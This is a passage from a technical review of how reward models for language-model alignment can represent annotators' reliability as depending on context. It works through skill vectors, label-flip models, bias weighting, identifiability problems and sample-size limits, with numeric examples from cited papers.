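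Recent work applies expectation-maximisation to preference labels. *RE-PO* (2025) uses the E-step to estimate the probability that each label is correct, then gives labels that are probably wrong less weight in training the language model. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) fits a confusion matrix, a table of how often an annotator gives each verdict when each verdict is true. It then averages the entries for correct verdicts into one reliability score per annotator. According to the paper, annotators do not lose credit for receiving ambiguous comparisons, because the method estimates the true preferences at the same time. But each annotator's score is the same for every task, so a lawyer and a programmer with opposite strengths would be rated equally reliable.

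### A skill vector and a task vector

Subjects often draw on the same skills, and a model can exploit this by describing both people and tasks in terms of a few skills. The reliability function is then an inner product, which multiplies each skill by the task's need for it and adds the results:

β_j(x) = u_j · v(x) = u_j1·v_1(x) + … + u_jK·v_K(x)

Here u_j lists annotator j's K skills and v(x) lists how much the task depends on each. Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010) used an inner product to estimate expertise for image labels, and Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022) used one for demonstrations. Daniels-Koch and Freedman cite both. With one task vector per subject, the model needs K(m + g) numbers for m annotators and g subjects. For two skills, 40 annotators and 10 subjects, that is 100 instead of the table's 400.

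Suppose the two skills are law and French. A lawyer has skills of 2.0 and 0.2, and a translator has 0.5 and 1.6. Each has judged English questions about tenancy, which depend only on law, and French questions about recipes, which depend only on French. Neither has seen a French question about tenancy, but other annotators' results suggest that it depends equally on both skills. With a reward gap of 1, the model predicts:

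| | English tenancy question | French recipe question | French tenancy question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector (law, French) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Lawyer | β = 2.0, 88% right | β = 0.2, 55% right | β = 1.10, 75% right |
| Translator | β = 0.5, 62% right | β = 1.6, 83% right | β = 1.05, 74% right |

For the lawyer, the last cell is 0.5 × 2.0 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 1.10. If each cell were estimated separately, we could not predict the last one for either person.

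The prediction may still be wrong, because adding skills lets a strong one make up for a missing one. A lawyer who can barely read French cannot apply legal knowledge to a French answer. Making log β a weighted sum of the log skills penalises the weaker skill more. With the same task vector, β becomes the square root of the skills' product. The lawyer then has a β of √(2.0 × 0.2) = 0.63 and an accuracy of 65%, while the translator has √(0.5 × 1.6) = 0.89 and 71%, which reverses their order. If only the weaker skill counted, the accuracies would be 55% for the lawyer and 62% for the translator.

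All three versions agree on the two kinds of question the annotators have already judged. Only results on questions that combine the skills can distinguish the versions, so a project that plans to rely on predictions for such questions should first test some annotators on French legal gold items. The logarithmic version also has the advantage that β can never fall below zero.

To fit the model, developers can alternate between fitting the skills and fitting the task vectors, or train both together with the reward model. They choose the K that best predicts held-out choices. The data must include annotators who worked on several subjects. If every lawyer in the pool judges only English law, developers can't estimate how good their French is. The fitted skills have no names, and many different pairs of skill and task vectors give exactly the same β, so calling a skill "law" is an interpretation.

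A model that describes annotators by a few shared skills also leaves out knowledge that only one person has. A programmer who once took a landlord to court may judge questions about deposits very well, but the model would predict their performance on those questions from their general legal skill.

### What is known about the annotator

None of these formulas gives much information about an annotator who has not yet judged anything. For such a person, β can depend on facts the project already has, such as training, occupation and languages. The survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes work that makes β a function of demographic or background information.

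On their own, such facts give a person the same β in every subject. To make β depend on context, the effect of each fact has to differ between subjects. For subject k and p facts c_j1 to c_jp about annotator j, one simple form is:

log β_j(x) = γ_k0 + γ_k1·c_j1 + … + γ_kp·c_jp

Suppose the constant on legal questions is −1.2 and a law degree adds 1.9. Someone without the degree has β = e^(−1.2) = 0.30, and someone with it has β = e^0.7 = 2.0. On coding questions, the degree might add nothing. With p facts about each annotator and g subjects, the model has (p + 1)g parameters regardless of the number of annotators, so five facts and 10 subjects give 60. Given gold items or an already fitted reward model, we can estimate these parameters with an ordinary regression.

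The recruiting rules of HelpSteer3-Preference are a crude version of this model, because HelpSteer3-Preference uses them to admit or exclude annotators without estimating how much better the qualified ones are at the task.

This model fails to separate people with the same record, because it gives them the same β. For example, it can't distinguish a tax lawyer from a housing lawyer if their records show only that both have law degrees. Partial pooling adds a personal correction for each annotator, which stays small until their own labels justify a larger one. It combines the advantages of this model and the table.

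Using demographic facts also risks treating different preferences as low expertise. If people from one country often disagree with the majority because they want something else, their fitted β may be low, and their labels would then be discounted. The survey also describes a personalised reward model in which facts about the annotator change the reward, through a similar equation. Anyone who includes background information has to decide whether it should affect β or the reward.

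### Reliability that depends on the pair of answers

Some pairs of answers to the same prompt are harder to judge than others, so another group of formulas makes β depend on the two answers as well as the prompt:

P(A over B) = σ(β(x, A, B) · Δ)

*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model according to how well an annotator's choice is expected to match their true values. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* describes the adjustment as a β based on estimated difficulty. The estimate can come from clicks and time spent, or from a language model's prediction. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. *Reliability-Aware Preference Learning for LLM Reward Models* (2025), cited in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026), appears to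 be the later journal version of *Scalable Oversight*.

For example, suppose people choose the factually correct answer 88% of the time when the fact is easy to check and 50% of the time when it is hard. With equal numbers of easy and hard pairs, they choose it 69% of the time overall, and an ordinary reward model gives factual accuracy a weight of 0.80. If β is 1 for the easy pairs and 0 for the hard ones, the hard pairs have no effect and the weight rises to 2.0.

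The method requires a good estimate of difficulty before training begins. Time spent is an ambiguous measure of difficulty, since an annotator may finish quickly because the pair is easy or because they did not look for the mistake. A β without an annotator index also treats the wrong deadline as equally hard to spot for the lawyer and the tenant.

### Flipped labels

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, leave β alone and add a second stage. The annotator first forms a preference by the Bradley-Terry model, and then the recorded label flips with a probability ε that depends on the comparison. If p is the original chance of a label, the chance of seeing it in the data is

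(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p), with ε = σ(ω · h + ω₀)

Here h holds six features: the average and the difference, across the two answers, of length, log-probability under the language model, and the reward implied by the language model's own probabilities. With the constant, there are seven parameters. For ε below 0.5, this is equivalent to guessing at random on a share 2ε of items, except that the share now varies with the comparison. For ε above 0.5, labels are wrong more often than right, which a nonnegative β cannot represent.

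Training alternates between the language model and the flipping model, after a warm-up in which the flipping model learns from the partly trained language model. The method gives less weight to labels to which the language model assigns low probability. With ε = 0.2, a label assigned a probability of 90% keeps 73% of its usual weight, while one assigned 10% keeps 23%. This helps when unlikely labels are mistakes, but a specialist who alone spots a wrong deadline also produces an unlikely label, and nothing in h identifies the specialist.

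The features stay the same when the two answers swap places. The model can therefore learn that mistakes are common when the answers differ greatly in length, but not that annotators favour the longer one. An annotator who favours longer answers makes mistakes only when the longer answer is worse, and the features can be identical whether it is better or worse.

Xu and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets after flipping up to 40% of the labels by simulation. These figures show how often a small language model, Pythia-1B, ranked clean test pairs correctly after training:

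| Dataset and share of labels flipped | Standard training (DPO) | Best other robust method | Flipping model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, 0% | 68.2% | 70.8% | 73.1% |
| UltraFeedback, 40% | 51.9% | 54.1% | 70.8% |
| HH Golden, 0% | 98.9% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| HH Golden, 40% | 58.6% | 62.0% | 98.8% |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on the labels without a separate reward model. The gain also appeared with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, which reached 78.9% on UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, compared with 65.0% for DPO.

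The simulated mistakes were unusually easy to predict. The researchers flipped every pair whose simulated flip probability passed 0.8, and a flipping model that used only length features produced estimates that had a 0.94 correlation with the true probabilities. Real mistakes depend on who is judging and what they know, so length would be a much weaker predictor of them. The results with no added flips are more relevant to natural errors, but they provide little evidence about people because UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4. On that dataset, the method also did not produce better answers than DPO. When another language model judged the answers, the method's won 66.9% of comparisons against the starting model's, compared with 67.0% for DPO's.

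The paper's two main theorems also leave out the start of training, when both the preferences and the flip probabilities are unknown. One theorem shows that training recovers the right preferences if the flip probabilities are correct, and the other shows that the flip probabilities converge quickly if the preferences are correct.

### Lower β where a bias is suspected

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* lowers β for labels that look like the product of a cognitive bias, such as anchoring on a first impression. A language model acts as judge and estimates the probability D that the chosen answer reflects such a bias. The formula is

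β = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the threshold and k sets how sharply β drops around it. In the larger experiment, k was 30 and θ was 0.40. A label with D = 0.3 then gets β = 0.95, and one with D = 0.5 gets β = 0.05, so the formula works almost like a switch that removes suspect labels.

Because D depends on which answer the annotator chose, this β does not give a consistent model of choice. Suppose the sound answer is better by 2, and β is 0.95 for choosing it and 0.05 for choosing the biased one. The two choices would then have probabilities of 87% and 48%, which add up to more than 100%. In training, this β works as a weight on the label. The other formulas for β give the same value whichever answer the annotator picks.

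That difference explains most of the results. Each question had a right answer and a typical biased answer, and simulated annotators preferred the biased one three times out of four. If β is positive and the same for both choices, the reward model must learn that the biased answer is better, because most of the labels favour it. With β = 1, the learned gap (the right answer's reward minus the biased answer's) is log(0.25/0.75) = −1.10. With β = 0.95 for labels that favour the right answer and 0.05 for labels that favour the biased one, the gap is about +2.5, because the minority of sound labels now outweighs the rest.

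On the CogBias dataset, which has 2,900 test questions, the language model chose the right answer 42.4% of the time before training. Training with a fixed β lowered this to about 1.7% for every value tested, while training with the bias-dependent β raised it to 67.6%. When biased and sound labels were equally common, accuracy was 47.9% with the fixed β and 82.7% with the bias-dependent β. On the BRU dataset, which has only 21 test questions, accuracy was 49.2% with the bias-dependent β and about 9% to 10% with the fixed values.

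A further test on BRU used a symmetric β, which depended only on how likely the situation was to provoke a bias and not on the answer chosen. Accuracy was 9.4%, almost the same as with a fixed β. The paper takes this as a sign that the chosen answer carries important information. The result was unavoidable here, because no symmetric β can overturn a majority that leans the wrong way.

The extra information therefore comes from the judge, and the method works only where the judge is good. On CogBias, results improved by over 80 percentage points for all 21 types of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four that it recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each type to reverse the judge's scores where they usually pointed the wrong way, and chose k and θ on questions with known answers. For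 the deposit question, the method would help only if the judge knew the deadline, in which case developers might do better to ask the judge directly. The paper acknowledges that letting a language model reinterpret people's choices risks paternalism.

### Choosing the contexts

Most of these formulas don't specify what counts as one context. Subject labels are the easiest to understand, and they match the way projects recruit, but many prompts fit more than one. Liu and colleagues classify a question about why petrol prices rose after a presidential election as economics, although one of the two answers they show blames the president, so political knowledge matters too. Combining categories quickly increases the number of parameters. With ten subjects and eight languages, each annotator has 80 parameters if every combination has its own β, but only 18 if log β is the sum of one number for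 the subject and one for the language. Using the sum assumes that being good at French helps equally in every subject.

Clustering avoids labelling prompts by hand. A program groups prompts whose embeddings (the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent texts) are close together, and each group becomes a column of the table. However, prompts that are close in topic can need different skills. A request for a polite letter to a landlord and a question about the landlord's deadline would probably fall in the same cluster, but only the second needs legal knowledge.

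Using the embedding itself as x, in a logistic function or a task vector, removes the boundaries between groups. It also makes the result harder to check, because nobody can tell from 4,096 weights whether they describe legal knowledge or a preference for long sentences. Compressing the embedding to a few dimensions first reduces the number of weights, but the dimensions that best describe the text may not be the ones that matter for reliability.

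A category that is too broad hides variation, just as a single β per person does. Suppose an annotator has β = 2 on tenancy and 0.2 on patents, and "law" contains equal numbers of both. With a reward gap of 1, the table's entry for law would be about 0.92, which fits neither topic and predicts poorly at other gaps. At a gap of 3, it implies an accuracy of 94%, but the true average is 82% because the annotator is still close to guessing on patents. If accuracy stops rising as the reward gap grows, the category may be mixed, though lapses of attention produce the same pattern.

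Broad categories can also make equally skilled people look different. Suppose two annotators have these same skills, but tenancy makes up 80% of the first one's legal questions and 20% of the second one's. Their accuracies on law are 81% and 62%, so the table gives them β values of about 1.5 and 0.5. Anyone using the table to choose a lawyer would prefer the first without good reason. Assigning questions at random within each category prevents this error, although the average still doesn't show where each person is strong.

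Even a single medical specialty may be too broad a category, since research on medical training suggests that a physician's performance on one case is a poor predictor of performance on the next. But splitting every category until it is uniform would leave almost no labels in each one. It is more practical to split a category along one plausible line, such as tenancy and patents within law, and keep the split only if annotators' accuracies on the two halves differ by more than chance would explain.

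### The formulas compared

The parameter counts in this table are for 40 annotators and 10 subjects, and leave out the reward model's own parameters.

| Form | Parameters | What must be observed | How to fit it | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, β_j^(k) | mg = 400 | Annotator and subject of each label | Gold items, or alternating with the reward model | Empty cells; variation within a subject |
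| Bump around a centre | m(4d + 1) = 520 with 3 features per answer | Annotator and features of both answers | Gradual adjustment of centre and widths; Daniels-Koch and Freedman set them by hand | People with two fields; flat far from the centre |
| Logistic function of features | m(D + 1) = 840 with 20 features | Annotator, features, and overlap or gold items | Expectation-maximisation | Mistakes that most annotators share |
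| Skill and task vectors | K(m + g) = 100 with 2 skills | Annotators who worked on several subjects | Alternating, or together with the reward model | Questions that need every skill at once |
| Facts about the annotator, by subject | (p + 1)g = 60 with 5 facts | Background of each annotator, and subject | Regression on gold items or fitted scores | People with the same record but different skill |
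| Difficulty of the pair | Depends on the estimate of difficulty | Time, clicks or a predicted difficulty | Estimate difficulty first, then train | Pairs that are hard for some people only |
| Flip probability | 7 | Length, log-probability and implied reward of both answers | Alternating with the language model | Lone experts; a taste for one kind of answer |
| Weight for suspected bias | 2, plus the judge | The judge's estimate for the chosen answer | Tuning on questions with known answers | Biases that the judge cannot recognise |

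## When can low expertise be told apart from weak or different preferences?

Since β and the reward gap Δ affect choices only through their product, a low β and a small gap can produce the same choices. Suppose an annotator picks the better answer 88% of the time on legal questions and 62% of the time on music questions. The log-odds, log(P / (1 − P)), which equal βΔ, are 2.0 and 0.5. The annotator may know less about music, so that β falls from 2.0 to 0.5 while the gap stays at 1. Or the music answers may be closer in quality, so that β stays at 2.0 and the gap falls from 1 to 0.25. If the reward model can set the scale of its scores separately in each subject, no number of labels from one person can distinguish these explanations.

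Hiring a more expert annotator helps more when the cause is low expertise than when it is a weak preference. If the annotator knows little about music, hiring a musician with β = 4 would raise accuracy on those pairs from 62% to 98%. If the answers were nearly equal, the same musician would be right only 73% of the time, and choosing the better answer would matter little.

### What a second annotator adds

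Now let a lawyer and a law student judge the same pairs. The lawyer's log-odds are 2.0 in law and 0.5 in music, and the student's are 1.0 and 0.5. At least two explanations fit these numbers exactly:

| | Both know little about music | The music answers were nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward gap, law and music | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0.25 |
| Lawyer's β, law and music | 2.0 and 0.5 | 2.0 and 2.0 |
| Student's β, law and music | 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 2.0 |

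In both columns, the lawyer's β is twice the student's in law and equal to it in music. These ratios match because the two people faced the same gap, which cancels when we divide one person's log-odds by the other's. But the pair are poor judges of music in one column and excellent judges in the other, where the student is better at judging music than law.

Freedman and colleagues prove that if several annotators compare the same two items, the results put all their β values on a common scale, but the absolute values follow only if the gap between the items' rewards is known. Yamagata and colleagues, in *Relatively Rational* (2024), estimate the ratios between annotators' β values together with the rewards, without calibration data. Both results assume that the annotators share one reward function. The ratios are enough to choose the best available annotator within a subject, but not to decide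 how much a legal label should count against a musical one, or whether a subject needs better annotators.

People usually judge a pair only once, so nobody can observe one person's log-odds on one pair. If three people judge the same pairs, their agreement rates can be used instead. Suppose each person is equally accurate on every pair and makes mistakes independently, and let c be twice a person's accuracy minus 1. For any two people, twice their agreement rate minus 1 equals the product of their values of c. If the three pairings of annotators agree on 67.5%, 59.1% and 55.5% of comparisons, the products are about 0.35, 0.18 and 0.11. The only accuracies that fit are 88%, 73% and 62%, or 12%, 27% and 38%. Two annotators give only one agreement rate, which fits many combinations of accuracies. Even with three, the method gives only each person's accuracy, which depends on both β and the gap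 and so can't separate them.

Having two people judge several of the same pairs also helps separate low skill from a different standard. If they share a reward function and differ only in β, their log-odds must be proportional across all the pairs in a subject. For example, if a lawyer's log-odds on three legal pairs are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.4, a student with half the lawyer's β must have 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2. If the student's second value is −0.5 instead, no positive β fits all three. The student either wants something different on that pair or makes a systematic error there, and the choices are consistent with both explanations.

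### Fixing the scale between subjects

To compare β between law and music, researchers need a quantity that they either know in each domain or can assume is the same in both.

Most reward models share their weights across subjects, which can help tell low expertise apart from weak preferences. In a linear reward model, an answer's score is a weighted sum of its features, with the same weights for every prompt. If an invented citation lowers the score of a legal answer by 1, it also lowers the score of an answer about music by 1. Pairs that differ only by an invented citation then have the same score gap in both subjects, so a drop in log-odds must come from lower expertise, β. But an invented citation may in fact matter half as much in music. Someone with β = 2 in both subjects would then have log-odds of 2 in law and 1 in music, and the model's estimate of their expertise would wrongly be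 half as high in music.

Sharing also requires the subjects to have something in common. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that comparisons determine only the weights that affect differences between answers. If legal pairs differ only in their deadlines and musical pairs only in their composers, no weight connects the two subjects, and the comparisons again can't determine the scale. The same problem can arise with a large neural network because it is flexible enough to use one scale for law and another for music.

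Gold items have a known right answer, so a project can use them to measure how often a person is right. But it can calculate β only if it also knows the gap, meaning how much better the right answer is. If the lawyer is right on 88% of legal gold items and 62% of musical ones, the lower score may reflect smaller gaps in the musical items rather than less expertise.

The accuracy implied by a given β depends on the units of the utility gap, as an example from Freedman and colleagues shows. They treat three kinds of COVID-19 test as annotators and derive each one's β from its published accuracy. Their β values of 0.36, 1.32 and 2.54 correspond to accuracies of 59%, 79% and 93% when the gap is 1. But the utilities they list range from 0.5 to 8, and at the largest gap, 7.5, a test with β = 2.54 would make about five errors in a billion comparisons. They appear to have calculated β on one scale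 and listed the utilities on another.

A trusted set of labels can also be used to check a model after training. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* describes a method by Czempin and colleagues that learns a context-dependent β for each annotator together with a neural reward model, and uses a trusted subset of the data to choose among versions of the trained model. This can reject a version that ranks answers badly, but it would not distinguish two versions that predict the same choices.

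A reference annotator whose β is the same in both subjects would fix the scale without any known gaps. If the student's β is 1 in both law and music, the student's log-odds imply that the music gap is half the legal one. The lawyer's β must then fall from 2 in law to 1 in music. This is a third explanation of the same data, between the two in the table. It depends on the assumption that the student judges both subjects equally well. Such an annotator is presumably hard to find, and it is presumably even harder to verify that their β is the same in both subjects.

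Very easy pairs also provide some information, because guessing limits accuracy however large the gap between the answers is. Half of all guesses are wrong, so an annotator who is right on only 80% of the most obvious musical pairs must be guessing on about 40% of them. A small gap between the answers can't explain those errors. Anyone can reject an answer about football to a question about music, so a mistake there suggests inattention. An answer that credits Beethoven with *The Magic Flute* is a better test, because it is obviously wrong only to someone who knows a little about music. The method also assumes that annotators guess when they don't know. If ignorance only lowers β, accuracy has no such limit.

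### The constraint used on PRISM

Liu and colleagues estimated a table of β values from PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot answers. They turned the scores from the first turn of each conversation into 42,306 comparisons, and sorted the annotators into 14 groups and the questions into 22 topics. They proposed to fit the resulting 308 values of β, one for each group in each topic, jointly with a linear reward. To make the values identifiable, they set β to 1 in the first topic for every group.

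Liu and colleagues fix 14 values of β, but the model needs only one to be fixed. All the groups and topics share one set of reward weights, so the only change that leaves the model's predictions the same is to multiply all the weights by some number and divide every β by it. Fixing a single β rules this out. Fixing the other 13 assumes that all the groups are equally reliable in the first topic. Liu and colleagues give no evidence for this assumption, and it conflicts with the purpose of a model in which reliability varies between groups.

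Suppose group A has a β of 2 in the first topic and 1 in the second, while group B has 0.5 and 1. All true gaps are 1, and both groups supply equal numbers of labels. In the first topic, the better answer wins 88% of group A's comparisons and 62% of group B's, or 75% overall. The model must use β = 1 for both groups in that topic, so it learns a gap of 1.11. The shared weights carry this gap over to the second topic, where both groups get an estimated β of 0.90. The two estimates are correctly equal, but they imply that each group became slightly less reliable, when group A's reliability halved and group B's doubled.

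The choice of first topic also matters, because with 14 constraints, putting a different topic first would change the estimates themselves. If there were only one constraint, fixing a different β would change only the units.

Fourteen constraints would be the right number for a different model, in which each group has its own reward weights. The scale would then be free in each group separately, and each β would describe a group's reliability relative to its own performance in the first topic, so comparing β between groups would be meaningless.

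This alternative is hard to dismiss in PRISM because participants seem to have scored only the answers in their own conversations. If so, almost no answer was scored by more than one participant, and the estimates for different groups are connected only through the shared reward weights. People who ask different questions may also receive answer pairs with different typical gaps, even within one topic.

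More seriously, a group with different values can look like a group with little skill. Suppose the shared reward depends only on accuracy, but one group gives friendliness a weight of 1 and accuracy a weight of 0.2, and applies this standard with β = 1. In every pair, one answer is more accurate by 1 unit. That answer is friendlier by 1 unit in half of the pairs and less friendly by 1 unit in the other half. The group then chooses the more accurate answer 77% of the time in the first half and 31% in the second, which averages 54%. The best-fitting β is about 0.16, so the group's members appear to be nearly guessing even though they are judging quite carefully by another standard.

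One could fit separate reward weights for each group and check whether they predict new choices better than separate β values do. If they did, the groups would differ at least partly in what they want. In PRISM, this would be difficult without first simplifying the features, because the reward has 3,072 weights and the average group supplied only about 3,020 comparisons.

### Why two options make expertise harder to measure

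Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, train a language model and estimate annotators' expertise at the same time, using nothing but the labels and the identity of each annotator. Their labels are classes or multiple-choice answers, so each item has a correct label and there are no reward gaps. If the language model gives an option the probability p, an annotator with expertise e chooses it with probability

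P = e·p + (1 − e)/K

where K is the number of options. Someone with e = 1 follows the language model's probabilities, and someone with e = 0 guesses.

In simulations with three annotators, the method put them in the right order on all five question-answering datasets and for every mixture of skill. Its estimates of how skilled they were are less dependable. These are the values learned for an annotator who was right 90% of the time and worked alongside two who were right 10% of the time:

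| Dataset | Options | Learned expertise |
|---|---|---|
| PubMedQA | 3 | 0.98 |
| ARC | 4 | 0.96 |
| OpenBookQA | 4 | 0.84 |
| RiddleSense | 5 | 0.90 |
| PIQA | 2 | 0.28 |

Ghiasvand and colleagues attribute the low value on PIQA to expertise being "only weakly identifiable" on tasks with two options. With K = 2, the formula becomes P − ½ = e(p − ½), which is again a product, so different values of e and p can give the same P. If an annotator chooses an option 70% of the time, e could be 0.5 with the language model giving that option a probability of 90%, or 1 with the model giving it 70%.

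A similar product appears with more than two options, but wrong answers then reveal more about expertise. If one of five options is absurd, an annotator with e = 0.9 picks it 2% of the time and one with e = 0.5 picks it 10% of the time, even if nobody is sure which of the other four is right. With two options, ruling out an absurd one settles the answer, so only completely obvious items are this informative. Preference labels have two options, and on most pairs the better answer is not obvious.

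Part of the error on PIQA probably comes from the simulation. Ghiasvand and colleagues describe annotators who are right 10% of the time as near-random. But with two options, these annotators are wrong 90% of the time, so reversing their labels would make them as useful as the expert's. The formula doesn't allow a negative e, so it can only give these labels zero weight. With two options and perfect predictions, the expert's 90% accuracy corresponds to e = 0.8, not 0.9, but the learned 0.28 is still far too low.

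For context-dependent expertise, the size of the estimates matters as much as their order. The same annotator was equally accurate on PIQA and OpenBookQA, but anyone comparing the estimates of 0.28 for PIQA and 0.84 for OpenBookQA would conclude that the annotator knew far less about PIQA's subject. A version of REALM with a separate expertise value for each annotator and task beat ordinary training in every test, but those tests used ARC, OpenBookQA and RiddleSense, which have four or five options.

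Training can improve even when estimates of size are poor. On a real two-option dataset, in which crowd workers judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks, REALM reached 92.4% accuracy with the medium-sized model, compared with 84.7% for ordinary training. Each comment had only one label, so the connection between different workers' comments came from the language model itself. The researchers had built the pool from the 150 workers who agreed most with the gold labels and the 150 who agreed least, which makes good and bad workers unusually easy to tell apart. On another dataset, labelled by trained raters of similar quality, REALM made almost no difference.

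### When the majority is wrong

If β may be negative, the sign of the rewards is undetermined as well as their scale, because multiplying every reward and every β by −1 leaves all the probabilities unchanged. In the flipped solution, the annotators who always prefer the worse answer count as the reliable ones. Forbidding a negative β doesn't remove the problem, because a reward model fitted to people who mostly prefer the worse answer will still learn the reversed ranking.

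*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) deliberately uses negative values. Its method, TriTrust, replaces β with a number α learned for each annotator. Training follows an annotator's labels when α is positive, ignores them when it is near zero, and reverses them when it is negative. The paper proves that the rewards and the α values are identifiable, up to a common scale and sign and a constant added to all the rewards, under two conditions. Comparisons must link all the items, directly or through other items. Any two annotators must also have judged some pair in common, or be connected through a chain of annotators who overlap in this way.

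The theorem gives each annotator one α for all subjects, but we can easily apply it to a reliability function by treating "the lawyer on law" and "the lawyer on music" as two different annotators. Every comparison belongs to one subject, so the annotators for law never share a pair with the annotators for music, and the network of annotators splits into one part per subject. Each part has its own free scale, which is the ambiguity in the table above, and its own free sign. The reward model could therefore rank musical answers correctly and legal answers in reverse, and we could not detect this from the labels alone.

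TriTrust resolves the sign by assuming that reliable annotators outnumber those who consistently prefer the worse answer. Training starts with all rewards at zero and equal trust in every annotator, so the first step follows the majority. Later steps raise trust in the annotators who agree with it. In simulations with three reliable annotators and one who consistently preferred the worse answer, TriTrust found the right direction in all 200 runs. With one reliable annotator and three opposed, it failed in all 200. Across mixtures of ten annotators, it succeeded about 99% of the time when reliable annotators were the majority.

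The result depends heavily on the initial rewards. When training started from large random rewards, it got the first of these mixtures right only 36% of the time, because those initial values determined which annotators were trusted.

The majority rule could be harmful in cases like the deposit question. If three tenants prefer the answer with the letter and one housing lawyer prefers the answer with the correct deadline, and this happens on many questions, TriTrust would learn to reverse the lawyer's labels. In a model with a separate α for each subject, the assumption has to hold in every subject, and it is most likely to fail in specialised ones.

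Information from outside the labels can sometimes outweigh a mistaken majority. In the PIQA simulation, two annotators who were wrong 90% of the time outnumbered one who was right 90% of the time, so only 37% of the labels were correct. The largest language model reached 26% accuracy with ordinary training, well below chance, and 76% with REALM. This is probably because the model's predictions about everyday physics were already accurate enough to agree with the expert more often than with the majority. On a subject where its predictions contained the same errors as the majority's labels, the same mechanism would make the results worse.

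The simulated opponents in TriTrust are also unlike most real people. They prefer the worse answer on every kind of pair, while someone who likes long answers is wrong only when the longer answer is worse. When TriTrust simulated an opponent who reversed some labels and answered reliably otherwise, the learned trust was near zero or slightly positive, so the method discards most of what that person knows. The main tests, on simulated robots, had no overlap, so the theorem does not cover them. TriTrust acknowledges that the shared reward model helps there only through the way training proceeds, and that this does not prove identifiability.

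### Absolute judgements as anchors

A project can also fix the scale by asking about single answers as well as pairs. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, start from a model in which people's impressions of an answer follow a bell curve with mean r and spread s. The chance of preferring the first answer to the second is

P = Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²))

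where Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, is an S-shaped curve much like σ. Doubling every r and every s changes nothing, so comparisons alone do not fix the scale.

Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no judgements about each answer do fix it. The judgements are whether the answer's value exceeds a lower threshold τ₁ and whether it exceeds a higher threshold τ₂. If z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals the two shares of "yes" judgements, then

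s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁

For example, suppose the thresholds are 0 for "acceptable" and 1 for "good". If 84% of judgements call an answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ is 1, z₂ is 0, and both r and s are 1. If 69% call another answer acceptable and 50% call it good, then r is again 1 but s is 2. The average impression of the two answers is the same, but people differ more about the second.

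This works between subjects only if "good" means the same in law as in music. That assumption would be risky for human judges, given how much the physicians in HealthBench differed in strictness from one criterion to another. The spread, s, also describes the answer, not any annotator. A large s could mean that people don't know enough to judge the answer or that they want different things from it.

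In their experiments, Fang and colleagues took the anchor judgements from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, and set the thresholds at fixed percentiles of the scores. They report better reward models on four datasets in which annotators often disagree. It is less clear that the learned spread describes people, because a fixed reward model gives an answer the same score every time. The share of "yes" judgements for that answer is therefore either 0% or 100%, and the formulas have no finite solution. The network still learns a finite spread, but this may partly reflect how hard the other model's scores are to predict from the text. Asking several people for the two judgements would be closer to what the theorem assumes.

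### Preferences and errors in general

All these methods assume some formula for how people make mistakes. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Armstrong and Mindermann asked what observers could learn without one. They describe a person as a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour, including any errors. For every possible reward function, some planner reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. An annotator who always picks the answer with the correct deadline may want correct deadlines and choose well, want wrong deadlines and choose badly every time, or want nothing and act from habit. Watching for longer doesn't help, because all three explanations predict the same choices in every situation.

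Armstrong and Mindermann prove that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough either, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as any other. For instance, adding two minus signs to the sensible description turns it into a description of someone who wants the opposite and always fails to get it.

Later work mostly accepts the result and looks for modest assumptions that get around it. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tests two such assumptions with simulated people in small grid worlds. The first is that the observer already knows the person's reward in some tasks, which serves the same purpose as gold items with known gaps. The second is that people are close to optimal, which is similar to, but stronger than, the assumption that most annotators do better than chance.

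For preference labels, the argument applies most directly to systematic error. The annotator whose log-odds shift by 0.8 towards the longer answer has a preference if length is part of the reward and a bias if it is not, but the choices are the same either way. Asking the annotator may not settle this, because people who choose by length may not know that they do.

Unlike an outside observer, developers can set the standard before anyone judges. If the guidelines require annotators to ignore length, the shift of 0.8 counts as an error whatever the annotator's own taste. For the deposit question, developers can specify that a wrong deadline outweighs a helpful letter, and a lawyer who chooses the letter anyway is then unreliable by that standard. Without such a rule, the lawyer may simply have weighed the two differently.

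## How much preference data does a context-dependent model need?

Even if a project already knows the reward gap of every pair, chance limits how precisely it can estimate one annotator's β in one subject. A context-dependent model needs many such estimates at once.

### The error in a single β

Each label is a choice with probability σ(βΔ). A small change in β moves the log-odds of that choice by Δ times as much. A two-way choice carries σ′(z) = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) units of statistical information about its own log-odds z, so n labels with the same gap give β a standard error of

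SE(β) = 1 / √(n · Δ² · σ′(βΔ))

The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. When β and Δ are both 1, σ′ is 0.197, and the standard error of the estimated β is 0.45 with 25 labels, 0.23 with 100 and 0.11 with 400. With 100 labels, the estimate for an annotator whose true β is 1 could easily fall anywhere from 0.56 to 1.44, which corresponds to an accuracy between 64% and 81%.

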